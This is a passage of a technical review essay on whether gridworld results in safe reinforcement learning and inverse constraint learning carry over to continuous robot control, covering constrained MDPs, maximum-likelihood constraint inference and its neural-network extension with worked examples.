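# Do gridworld results in safe reinforcement learning and constraint learning carry over to high-dimensional continuous control?

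## Constraints, demonstrations and test environments

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds limits on what the agent may do, such as requiring a robot arm not to strike a person or a car to keep its distance. The related field of constraint learning infers such limits from the recorded behaviour of an expert who respects them. Researchers in both fields have often tried new methods first on gridworlds, which are small environments of discrete cells where an agent moves one cell at a time. But the methods are mostly intended for robots and vehicles, whose positions, speeds and joint angles vary continuously. Whether a gridworld result carries over to these systems depends on the kind of result.

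### Rewards, costs and limits

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the agent's cell on a grid or the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

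A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a limit $d$. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the common formalism for safe exploration. By default, their cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so without discounting $d$ caps the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a recent suite of simulated robot tasks, call a policy safe when its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. With a 0-or-1 cost, a policy that takes 40 unsafe steps in half its episodes and none in the rest averages 20, so it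 would count as safe.

A limit of this sort is a soft constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the limit $d$ equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, normally zero, and soft when $d$ is higher. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. The stricter ones require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability one. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses a hard constraint at each step because even an optimal solution to the averaged problem can produce individual trajectories that violate the constraint.

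According to an inequality in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the probability that a trajectory ever enters an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting that expected number to 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of trajectories contain a violation, but a limit of 25 guarantees nothing about the share of trajectories. A "violation rate" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts trajectories or time steps.

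The simplest way to enforce a limit would be to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that no one can work out the right size of penalty before training. If it is too small the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. The standard alternative makes the penalty adjustable. Writing $J_r$ and $J_c$ for the expected total reward and cost, the problem becomes

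$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and moving $\lambda$ itself, which rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it. In principle the switch from limit to penalty costs nothing, since the two problems have the same optimal value, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey. PPO-Lagrangian, the method that recurs most often in this literature, applies the scheme to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small, bounded updates.

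### When nobody can write the cost down

All of this assumes a cost function, which the environment supplies in safe RL. For many real tasks, no one could write one. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of human drivers, whose implicit speed limit and minimum gap to the next car depend on traffic, weather and social custom. Constraint learning, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning or inverse constraint learning, tries to recover such rules from demonstrations. It usually assumes the reward is known, because otherwise many pairs of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour.

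The method is iterative. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates it with an expert who takes a detour from a start cell to a goal cell on a grid. The algorithm computes the best policy without constraints, which goes straight to the goal. Since the expert did not take this shorter route, the algorithm marks a region on it as forbidden. It then computes the best policy under the new constraint, finds another route that the expert avoided, forbids part of that too, and repeats the process until its own path matches the expert's.

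Continuous spaces have no cells to mark, so a trained classifier replaces the map. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the loop as an outer step that trains the classifier to distinguish states the learned policy visits from states the expert visits, and an inner step that retrains the policy to maximise reward under the current classifier. Many methods add a maximum-entropy model, which makes high-reward trajectories exponentially more probable, to judge how strongly the expert's avoidance of a route suggests a constraint.

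Even if this loop runs perfectly, it may not find the true constraint. The survey shows one set of demonstrations that any of three different forbidden regions would explain. An expert who walks around an obstacle gives evidence that the obstacle is forbidden, but not about whether a far corner is forbidden too, if no sensible route would cross it. The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, but this is a convention, and the true constraint may well be larger.

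### The test environments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known set of grids for safety research. Each grid is at most ten cells by ten, and the agent's only actions are to move left, right, up or down. In the island navigation task, a robot has to reach a goal without entering the water, even while learning. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. Grids for constraint learning are typically even simpler, with a start, a goal and some hidden obstacles that the algorithm must locate from an expert's paths.

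The main continuous environments run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Liu and colleagues built their constraint-learning benchmark from standard MuJoCo robots, blocking part of the track and adjusting some of the rewards so that an agent not given the constraint tends to break it. They also built a driving environment, HighD, from drone recordings of German motorways. Comparing a few of these tasks with the island grid illustrates the difference in size.

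| Task | Observation | Actions | True constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island navigation | grid of at most 10 × 10 cells | 4 discrete moves | never enter water |
| Biased Pendulum | 4 numbers | 1 real number | cart position at least −0.015 |
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 18 numbers | 6 real numbers | body position at least −3 |
| Blocked Ant | 113 numbers | 8 real numbers | body position at least −3 |
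| HighD, speed | 76 numbers | 2 real numbers | speed at most 40 m/s |

The four-legged Ant has a 113-dimensional observation, but its true constraint (last column) is a threshold on one coordinate. These high-dimensional control tasks are quite low-dimensional as constraint-learning problems.

Safe RL has a standard suite, Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built on MuJoCo. Three robots (a point that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car and a quadruped) have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after its software link to MuJoCo lost support, and added more robots and tasks with a speed limit. Hazard zones in Safety Gym are circles on the ground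 that a robot can cross, incurring a cost for each step inside, whereas the water on the island grid is fatal. A comparison between grids and robots can therefore also be a comparison between hard and soft constraints.

### The doubt about grids, and the case for them

In explaining why constraint learning needed a new benchmark, Liu and colleagues wrote that grids were the most popular test environments, but that a method's score on a grid is a poor guide to its performance in real applications, where states are continuous and have many dimensions. The 2024 survey, which shares several authors with the benchmark, repeats the point. Both works use it to argue for larger tests, but neither quantifies it. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) takes a similar view on a related problem. It includes an experiment in which a computer discovers learning algorithms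 by training on random gridworlds and then applies them to much harder tasks, including a simulated humanoid. The paper puts these results in an appendix, on the ground that so wide a gap between training and test tasks makes any conclusion from them questionable.

There is still a respectable case for small environments, and its most familiar part is that they need less computation. Bamford, Jiang and colleagues (2022) argue in *GriddlyJS* that grids drastically cut the computation needed for training and still pose the core difficulties of reinforcement learning, such as exploration, planning and generalisation. They concede that a grid cannot directly represent a continuous state space like those in MuJoCo.

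The argument that gridworlds save computation has weakened since then. CRAX runs its physics on graphics processors and trains up to 200 times faster than comparable suites on ordinary processors, fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could routinely use ten random seeds per experiment. Running so many simulations in parallel complicates safe training, however. The simulator advances thousands of copies of a task by a few steps between policy updates, but a CMDP limits the cost of a whole episode, and perhaps no copy has finished one when the policy is updated. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, start the copies at staggered points in the episode and combine the pieces to estimate the full cost. Their agents performed about as well as conventionally trained ones after much less training time. Gridworlds now run on graphics processors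 too and still need less computation, but a researcher with one good graphics card no longer has to choose them for lack of computing power.

Gridworlds have two other advantages that do not depend on hardware. First, policy iteration solves the policy step of constraint learning essentially exactly, by updating each cell's value and best action until nothing changes. A wrong constraint must therefore come from the inference or the data, not from a half-trained neural network. Second, the true constraint is visible on a map, so anyone can spot errors in the learned one, whereas a 113-dimensional space has no such map. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a test in which two experts, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks, both avoid water. The algorithm correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several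 harmless tiles that neither expert had visited.

Leike and colleagues proposed using gridworlds as a minimal safety check, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to behave well in the real world. Passing proves little, since a test suite cannot show that no problems exist, and simple grids leave out any difficulties that come from complexity. The proposal seems right as a rule of thumb, but an agent can also fail on a grid for reasons unrelated to safety. The same researchers found that their two deep-learning agents needed considerable tuning to do well even on the visible reward, because random moves are an inefficient way to explore a grid.

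### Four things that might carry over

The weakest claim of transfer is that a gridworld algorithm still runs in continuous control. Even this may fail, because the algorithm may list every state or sum over every possible trajectory, which is impossible when states are real-valued. Liu and colleagues call constructing an explicit forbidden set computationally intractable in continuous spaces, which is why the continuous methods learn a classifier. The policy solver can change too. The 2022 benchmark includes four constraint-learning methods under the same names on grids and on robots, but it uses policy iteration for the grids and PPO for most of the robot versions. In such cases, the objective and parts of the algorithm carry over.

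A stronger claim is that the ranking of methods carries over, so the method that does best on grids also does best on robots. A researcher who uses grids to choose between designs relies on this claim, even if every score changes. But rankings also shift within continuous control. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-RL methods on eight tasks and found that none was best on all of them. Disagreement between grids and robots therefore counts against grids only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between one robot task and another.

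Another claim is that the policy stays safe. For gridworlds, this must be a claim about the method, that if it yields a low violation rate on grids, it will also yield a low one in continuous control. The policy itself cannot run on a robot, because it chooses among four moves and the robot needs joint torques. A policy trained in a simulator can run on a physical robot with the same sensors and motors, so in that case the claim can be taken literally.

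A learned constraint should also mark the region that is really forbidden, and continue to do so when the task changes. Imitating the expert well does not guarantee this, since most of the methods did so on the benchmark's 7 × 7 grids while forbidding the wrong set of cells. An example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, with numbers added here, shows why this matters. A short route through a forbidden state earns 10 points and a longer, permitted route earns 9, and the expert takes the longer one. An outright ban on the forbidden state reproduces this choice, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the short route's reward to 8.5. If the permitted route then earns only 8, the agent with the ban still takes it, but the agent with the penalty goes through the forbidden state.

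On a grid, researchers can check a learned constraint by comparing a map of it with a map of the true constraint. For their simulated robots, Liu and colleagues plotted the inferred cost against the one coordinate that the true constraint depends on. They could do this only because they had defined the constraint on that coordinate themselves.

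## What gridworld experiments on constraint learning establish

Much of the work on constraint learning builds on an algorithm for small discrete environments from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019). The algorithm starts with a model that includes the reward and the effect of every action but lacks some of the real constraints. For example, a model of a car might allow speeds up to 500 km/h, while the demonstrations come from a road with a 100 km/h limit. The algorithm then searches for the missing constraints that would make the demonstrations most probable.

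### The maximum-entropy model and the greedy search

To do this, the algorithm needs a prediction of how an agent behaves under any given set of constraints. If experts always took the best permitted route, a single detour would prove that something blocked the direct way. People are less consistent than that, so Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues had introduced for inferring rewards. Let $R(\xi)$ be the total reward of a trajectory $\xi$, and $C$ the set of forbidden things. An agent follows $\xi$ with probability

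$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } \xi \text{ respects } C \text{, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,} \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ respecting } C} e^{R(\xi')} .$$

The partition function $Z(C)$ is a sum over all permitted trajectories up to some maximum length, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. A multiplier on the reward, which Scobee and Sastry absorb into $R$, determines how closely the agent optimises. The agent moves at random when the multiplier is zero and approaches a perfect optimiser as the multiplier grows.

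For $N$ independent demonstrations $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_N$ the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_N \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)} ,$$

as long as $C$ rules out none of them. If it rules out even one, the whole product is zero. The rewards in the numerator are the same whatever the constraint, so only $Z(C)$ matters. As *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) puts it, the candidate constraint sets merely rescale one constant, and the most likely set is the one with the smallest partition function.

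A constraint reduces $Z$ in proportion to the total probability, under the unconstrained model, of the trajectories it removes. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding any demonstration. If no demonstration uses a shortcut, that is strong evidence of a prohibition, but the absence of a long detour is hardly any evidence because the detour would be unlikely even without a constraint.

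Taken literally, this rule has a useless solution, which is to forbid every state and action that the demonstrations do not contain. Scobee and Sastry considered restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, or adding a penalty for size. They settled on building up the constraint one piece at a time. A piece is a single state, a single action or a single feature (some property of a step, such as the type of terrain). Each round has four steps:

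1. Work backwards from the last time step to compute the maximum-entropy policy under the constraints found so far.
2. Propagate the resulting probabilities forwards to find the share of trajectories that would touch each candidate at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that occurs in a demonstration, and select the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Add it to the constraint if it improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than a threshold. Otherwise stop.

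Finding the best combination of pieces is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for large cases is known. After $i$ rounds, the greedy search is guaranteed to have removed at least a fraction $1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best set of $i$ pieces would remove. This fraction is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%. The guarantee covers only how much probability is removed, not whether the pieces are real prohibitions.

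Step 4 measures fit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is how far the distribution of demonstrated trajectories is from the distribution the model predicts. Scobee and Sastry chose it over the probability of the demonstrations because that probability shrinks as the dataset grows, even if every demonstration is equally likely. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* adapts the same greedy search to several kinds of expert and, for the same reason, divides the log-probability by the number of demonstrations.

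### Three routes to a goal

A small example shows how the rule works and where it fails. Suppose that three routes lead to a goal, with total rewards of −2, −4 and −4, and that every demonstration takes the second route. Since $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$, the unconstrained partition function is about 0.172, and the second route has a probability of $e^{-4}/0.172 \approx 0.11$.

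| Forbidden routes | Partition function | Probability of one demonstration | Probability of ten demonstrations | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.172 | 0.11 | 0.0000000002 | 2.24 |
| first | 0.037 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| first and third | 0.018 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Assuming the first route is forbidden makes a single demonstration almost five times as probable, which seems reasonable because the expert passed up a clearly better option. Assuming the third route is forbidden as well only doubles the probability. This is weak evidence, because an expert free to use either of two equally good routes would take the second route half the time anyway. Over ten demonstrations, the factor of two grows to 1,024. An expert with a free choice would hardly ever pick the same route ten times in a row, so the evidence that the third route is forbidden is now strong.

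The maximum-likelihood rule does not use this difference. It forbids the third route after one demonstration, because the ban raises the demonstration's likelihood from 0.5 to 1. It would do the same for any unused route, since removing a route with positive probability always makes $Z$ smaller. The KL threshold does not help, because a ban on the third route lowers the divergence by 0.69 whether there is one demonstration or ten. The algorithm therefore imposes the ban after a single demonstration if the threshold is 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, and never imposes it if the threshold is 1.

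The threshold sets how low an unused route's reward must be for the algorithm to allow it. Suppose the first route is already forbidden and the third route's reward can vary. At a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids the third route only if it earns more than about −6.25. It would therefore forbid a route earning −6, even though an expert who can earn −4 on another route has an obvious reason not to take it.

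More demonstrations still help because they are likely to include more of the permitted routes. If the third route is permitted, the chance that the expert never uses it falls from one half with one demonstration to 1 in 1,024 with ten. Once the route appears in the data, the algorithm can no longer classify it as forbidden.

The slightly older method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) errs in the other direction. It treats a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost is strictly lower than the expert's. The first route meets this test, but the third only ties with the expert's route, so the method would miss a real ban on it however often the expert avoided it. Under the method's assumptions, everything it marks as unsafe is guaranteed to be unsafe. However, an agent relying on the result may enter hazards for which the demonstrations provided some evidence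 but not proof.

Methods other than the greedy search also tend to forbid too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, trace this tendency to the entropy term. A policy trained to keep its entropy high gives every reachable state some probability, so forbidding any state the expert did not visit improves the match with the expert. The learned constraint then bans everything the expert did not do, safe or not, and is likely to work poorly once the reward changes. To address this, they pool demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraint, so that the experts together visit more of the environment.

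Kim and colleagues also call exact recovery of the true constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems, because demonstrations cannot show what is forbidden away from the expert's path. They aim instead for a policy that is about as safe as the expert's and earns at least as much reward. Such a policy is enough if the agent will perform the same task as the expert, but not if the learned constraint has to work for a new task.

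### Tests on a synthetic grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry's main test used a 9 × 9 grid, with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The agent could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and the reward was minus the distance travelled. Some cells also produced a "green" or a "blue" feature. The researchers sampled 100 demonstrations from a version of the grid with hidden constraints, then gave the algorithm these demonstrations and the grid without the constraints. The algorithm selected a feature to constrain, then an action, then individual cells, in agreement with the true constraints.

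But it missed at least one constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An unconstrained agent would rarely make this move because it leads away from the goal, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. The omission is harmless while the goal stays where it is. If the goal moved to the top-left corner and the start to the bottom-right, an agent using the learned constraint would make the forbidden move immediately.

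Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten independent draws for each setting, and measured the share of selected constraints that were false. Lower thresholds produced more false constraints because the search ran longer, while more demonstrations produced fewer. With under ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned model matched the data very closely even though a large share of its constraints were wrong. A good fit to the expert can therefore result from too many constraints, and a researcher who checks only the fit would miss them. The threshold of 0.1 was a compromise that kept false constraints rare once there were enough demonstrations.

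The 2026 multi-objective study found a similar pattern on a 5 × 5 grid. False positives were most common with a single demonstration, then fell and levelled off as more were added, and the highest of four thresholds gave the fewest. On average over 50 random sets of demonstrations, the method found about 96% of the forbidden cells, and 13% of the cells it marked were harmless. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 2%, which is evidently the share of all harmless cells that the method marked. Scobee and Sastry use the same term for the share of marked constraints that are false, so the 13% is the figure comparable to theirs.

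In the same study's one result on grid size, the false positive rate rose slightly as the grid grew from 25 cells to 100, with the data fixed at 20 demonstrations, because the same trajectories covered a smaller part of the grid. A fourfold increase is far smaller than the step from a grid to a robot, so the small rise is weak evidence that the rate would stay low on a robot. The threshold is also sensitive to layout. According to the study's appendix, forbidding a cell in a bottleneck changes the partition function a lot, but forbidding one in open ground changes it very little because trajectories can pass on either side. A threshold tuned on a coarse grid may therefore be wrong for a finer one. If each cell is split into four, fewer trajectories cross each smaller cell, so forbidding one improves the fit by less, and the search may stop before it has covered the obstacle.

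Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room around an obstacle on the floor. They converted the paths into moves between one-foot-square cells. They had no predefined reward for walking, so they inferred one from recordings of the same task without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, though these were enough to make the others unlikely to be visited, and it wrongly marked three cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, at the risk of wrongly marking more cells.

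The result with real walkers is the best evidence in the study that the approach can work on more than simulated experts, since real walkers do not follow the maximum-entropy formula exactly. But the environment was still a small grid. A walker's position on a floor has two coordinates, and someone at walking pace can stop or turn within about a cell, so position alone describes a walker's state fairly well, though not a car's.

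### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain constraints

The formula for $P(\xi \mid C)$ holds exactly only if every action has a certain result. Otherwise it treats luck as if the agent had chosen it, because a trajectory in which chance happened to produce a high reward gets a higher probability than the environment would really give it. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, correct this with causal entropy, which lets each choice depend only on what has happened so far. The policy then comes from a backward recursion,

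$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a \text{ permitted}} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)} ,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The quantity $e^{V}$ at the start state takes over the role of the partition function, and the most likely constraint is the one that shrinks it the most. A single backward pass computes this reduction for every candidate, so the cost grows with the number of states and actions just as it does in the original method.

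A strict ban on a state may also be unworkable when actions have uncertain outcomes. On slippery ground, an agent may enter a forbidden cell by accident, so the ban could leave it with no permitted action. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which allow an action if its probability of leading into the forbidden state is below a limit. In principle, the algorithm also learns how much risk the expert accepts, by setting the limit as low as the demonstrations allow.

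The experiment did not test that part. The grid allowed movement in eight directions, and each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the other seven. The researchers fixed the limit at 25% for all cells. An accidental step into a particular cell had a probability of about 1.4%, compared with 90% for a deliberate one, so the limit easily separated the two. Given 100 demonstrations, the algorithm picked true constraints in its first five rounds. In the sixth, it chose a false constraint on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and it missed true constraints further out. The random slips had not made the problem noticeably harder, and the error again came from the demonstrations' limited coverage.

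*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents a method that returns a probability distribution over constraints, whereas earlier algorithms return a single best guess. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, each step proposes a penalty weight and a complete map that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every state. The method then solves for the policy under that proposal and computes how probable the policy makes the demonstrations. Many such steps build up a sample of plausible maps.

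In the three-route example, this approach keeps the distinction that the KL threshold discards. With the first route already ruled out, even odds on a ban on the third become 2 to 1 after one demonstration and 1,024 to 1 after ten. The result also depends on the starting odds, since an initial probability of 1% rises to 2% after one demonstration and 91% after ten. An agent could use these probabilities to treat a doubtful cell with some caution, or ask the expert about it. Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods, and their method also accepts trajectory fragments and imperfect demonstrations.

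According to the survey, sampling whole maps is intractable in continuous state spaces, and researchers have mainly validated the method on discrete states. In their earlier benchmark, Liu and colleagues also use a distribution over constraints, but they approximate it with a neural network.

### What the grid supplies for free

The failures in these experiments are more likely than the successes to carry over to continuous control. On a grid, the algorithm has an accurate model, an exact policy and a short list of candidate constraints, yet it still forbids harmless cells where the demonstrations are sparse. A better simulator or policy solver would not fix this. The successes depend on these advantages of the grid, which a robot task does not provide.

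Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a list of possible constraints. Their grid has 81 cells, eight moves and a few features, so the algorithm can evaluate about 90 candidates and choose the best. It also needs the probability of each next state after every action, which is easy to obtain when the researcher has written the grid's rules. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) notes that most previous methods worked only on discrete tables, handled only specific types of constraint, or assumed that the transition dynamics were known.

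Known dynamics make the exact policy step possible and give the share of trajectories through each cell without sampling error. The calculations are also fast. The 2026 study repeats them many times to separate the types of expert, yet a complete run on a 10 × 10 grid took less than five seconds on a laptop.

Computing a false positive rate requires a map of the true constraints, which the gridworld also provides. Even in the walking experiment, the researchers could compare the inferred cells with the obstacle's outline, but there is no such reference for the unwritten rules that motorway drivers follow.

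## How maximum-entropy methods move from grids to continuous control

Scobee and Sastry's greedy search maximises a likelihood by adding forbidden cells one at a time. To learn constraints for simulated robots, Anwar and colleagues maximised the same likelihood by training a neural network with gradient ascent, using trajectories from the simulator.

### From a list of cells to a classifier

On a grid, the logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of demonstrations $N$, is

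$$\mathcal{L}(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[R(\xi_i) + \log \mathbb{1}_C(\xi_i)\Big] - \log Z(C),$$

where $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 1 if the trajectory $\xi$ respects the constraint set $C$ and 0 if it does not. Anwar and colleagues replace this indicator with a classifier $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, a neural network with weights $\theta$ whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score $\zeta_\theta(\xi)$ is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step rules out the whole trajectory. The sum in the partition function becomes an integral:

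$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[R(\xi_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\Big] - \log \int e^{R(\xi)}\,\zeta_\theta(\xi)\,d\xi .$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a robot, but gradient ascent needs only the derivative of its logarithm. Because $\nabla\zeta = \zeta\,\nabla\log\zeta$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = \int \frac{e^{R(\xi)}\zeta_\theta(\xi)}{Z_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi)\,d\xi .$$

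The fraction is the probability of $\xi$ in the maximum-entropy model under the current constraint. The integral is therefore an average over trajectories from a policy $\pi_\theta$ that follows the model, and the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

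Averaging over repeated runs of the policy gives an estimate of the second term. Each update raises the scores of the expert's steps and lowers those of the current policy's steps. The algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities, because the simulator supplies the next states.

The three routes from the previous section have rewards of −2, −4 and −4, and the expert always takes the second. Without constraints, the model takes them 79%, 11% and 11% of the time. The gradient with respect to the logarithm of a route's score is the expert's share minus the model's share, or −0.79, +0.89 and −0.11, so the first route's score falls much faster than the third's. Once the first route is ruled out, the model splits evenly between the other two, and the gradient for the third becomes −0.5. It stays negative until the third route is ruled out as well. The continuous method therefore tends to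 forbid whatever the expert did not do, as the greedy search does.

A neural network may limit this tendency because it gives similar scores to similar states. The classifier for the Half-Cheetah robot had only 20 hidden units, too few to separate every unvisited state from the visited ones.

### Approximations in the training loop

Anwar and colleagues also add a regulariser, $-\delta\sum(1-\zeta_\theta(\xi))$, which favours scores close to 1 on both expert and policy trajectories. The weight $\delta$ is less than 1, and they used 0.5 or 0.6. If the regulariser is averaged over trajectories, as the likelihood terms are, it slows a false ban but does not prevent it. For a trajectory that only the policy takes, the likelihood lowers the score with a strength of $1/\zeta$, which is more than 1, while the regulariser raises it with a strength of $\delta$.

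The gradient assumes that the policy follows the maximum-entropy model exactly. A backward recursion achieves this on a grid. For robots, Anwar and colleagues train a policy network with PPO-Lagrangian and an added entropy term:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[1-\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big] - d\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is, and $\beta$ is the entropy weight. Without the constraint, the best policy follows trajectories with probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, which is the maximum-entropy model again, but PPO may stop at a worse policy. If PPO never finds a rewarding but forbidden shortcut, the policy's average includes no samples from it, so training gives the classifier no signal to mark it as forbidden.

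The budget $d$ should be zero for a hard constraint, but the classifier's output is never exactly 1, so every trajectory has some cost and no policy could meet that budget. Anwar and colleagues therefore call for a very small positive budget, which *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes as typical practice. With a budget of 0.01, the policy may take an outright forbidden route once in 100 runs. The appendix to the original paper offers a proof that the optimisation recovers the hard constraint, but the proof allows a different value of $\lambda$ for each trajectory. The algorithm has a single $\lambda$, which makes forbidden trajectories rare without excluding them, and it approaches the hard constraint only as the budget approaches zero.

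The appendix also lists 0.0 for both the budget and the entropy weight in every experiment. Unless these figures are rounded, the policy maximised reward under a constraint it could never quite meet, and $\lambda$ kept rising. Leaving out the entropy may have helped. Suppose the third route earned −6 and the first was already ruled out. A maximum-entropy policy with $\beta = 1$ would still take the third route 12% of the time, which would lower its score. A pure reward maximiser would never take it, so training would not push the classifier to forbid it. This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation that entropy causes excessive bans.

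Retraining the policy after every change to the classifier would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues make up to ten classifier updates with trajectories from the same policy. They correct for the mismatch with importance weights, which reduce the influence of trajectories that the new constraint makes less likely. The reward is the same before and after the update, so it cancels, and the exact weight is

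$$w(\xi) = \frac{Z_{\text{old}}}{Z_{\text{new}}}\prod_t \frac{\zeta_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)}{\zeta_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)} .$$

A product of this kind is unstable over a long trajectory. If each of 1,000 ratios is 1.01, the product is about 21,000. The algorithm therefore weights each step only by its own ratio and assumes that $Z$ has not changed.

Both simplifications introduce errors. Assuming a constant $Z$ ignores the main reason the likelihood improves, which is that $Z$ shrinks. Banning the first route in the example reduces it to about a fifth. Weighting steps separately also penalizes harmless ones. If an old trajectory enters a newly forbidden region at step 500, a policy that obeys the new constraint would avoid the whole trajectory, but the weights remove only the forbidden steps, so the scores of the harmless steps before them continue to fall. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy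 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a version of importance sampling that divides by the average weight and so does not need to assume a constant $Z$.

To keep these errors small, the updates stop early if the old and new policies differ too much. Anwar and colleagues measure the difference with upper bounds on the KL divergence in both directions. In the three-route example, their limit of 2.5 on the divergence from the new policy to the old stops the updates once the first route's score has fallen to about 3% of its previous value. The check in the other direction does not work here because the published bound is twice the logarithm of the average weight. That is negative whenever the classifier becomes stricter overall, but a KL divergence is never negative. On Half-Cheetah, Anwar and colleagues tested the method without importance weighting, without early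 stopping and without either, and concluded from five seeds that it needs both.

### Walls for robots with different bodies

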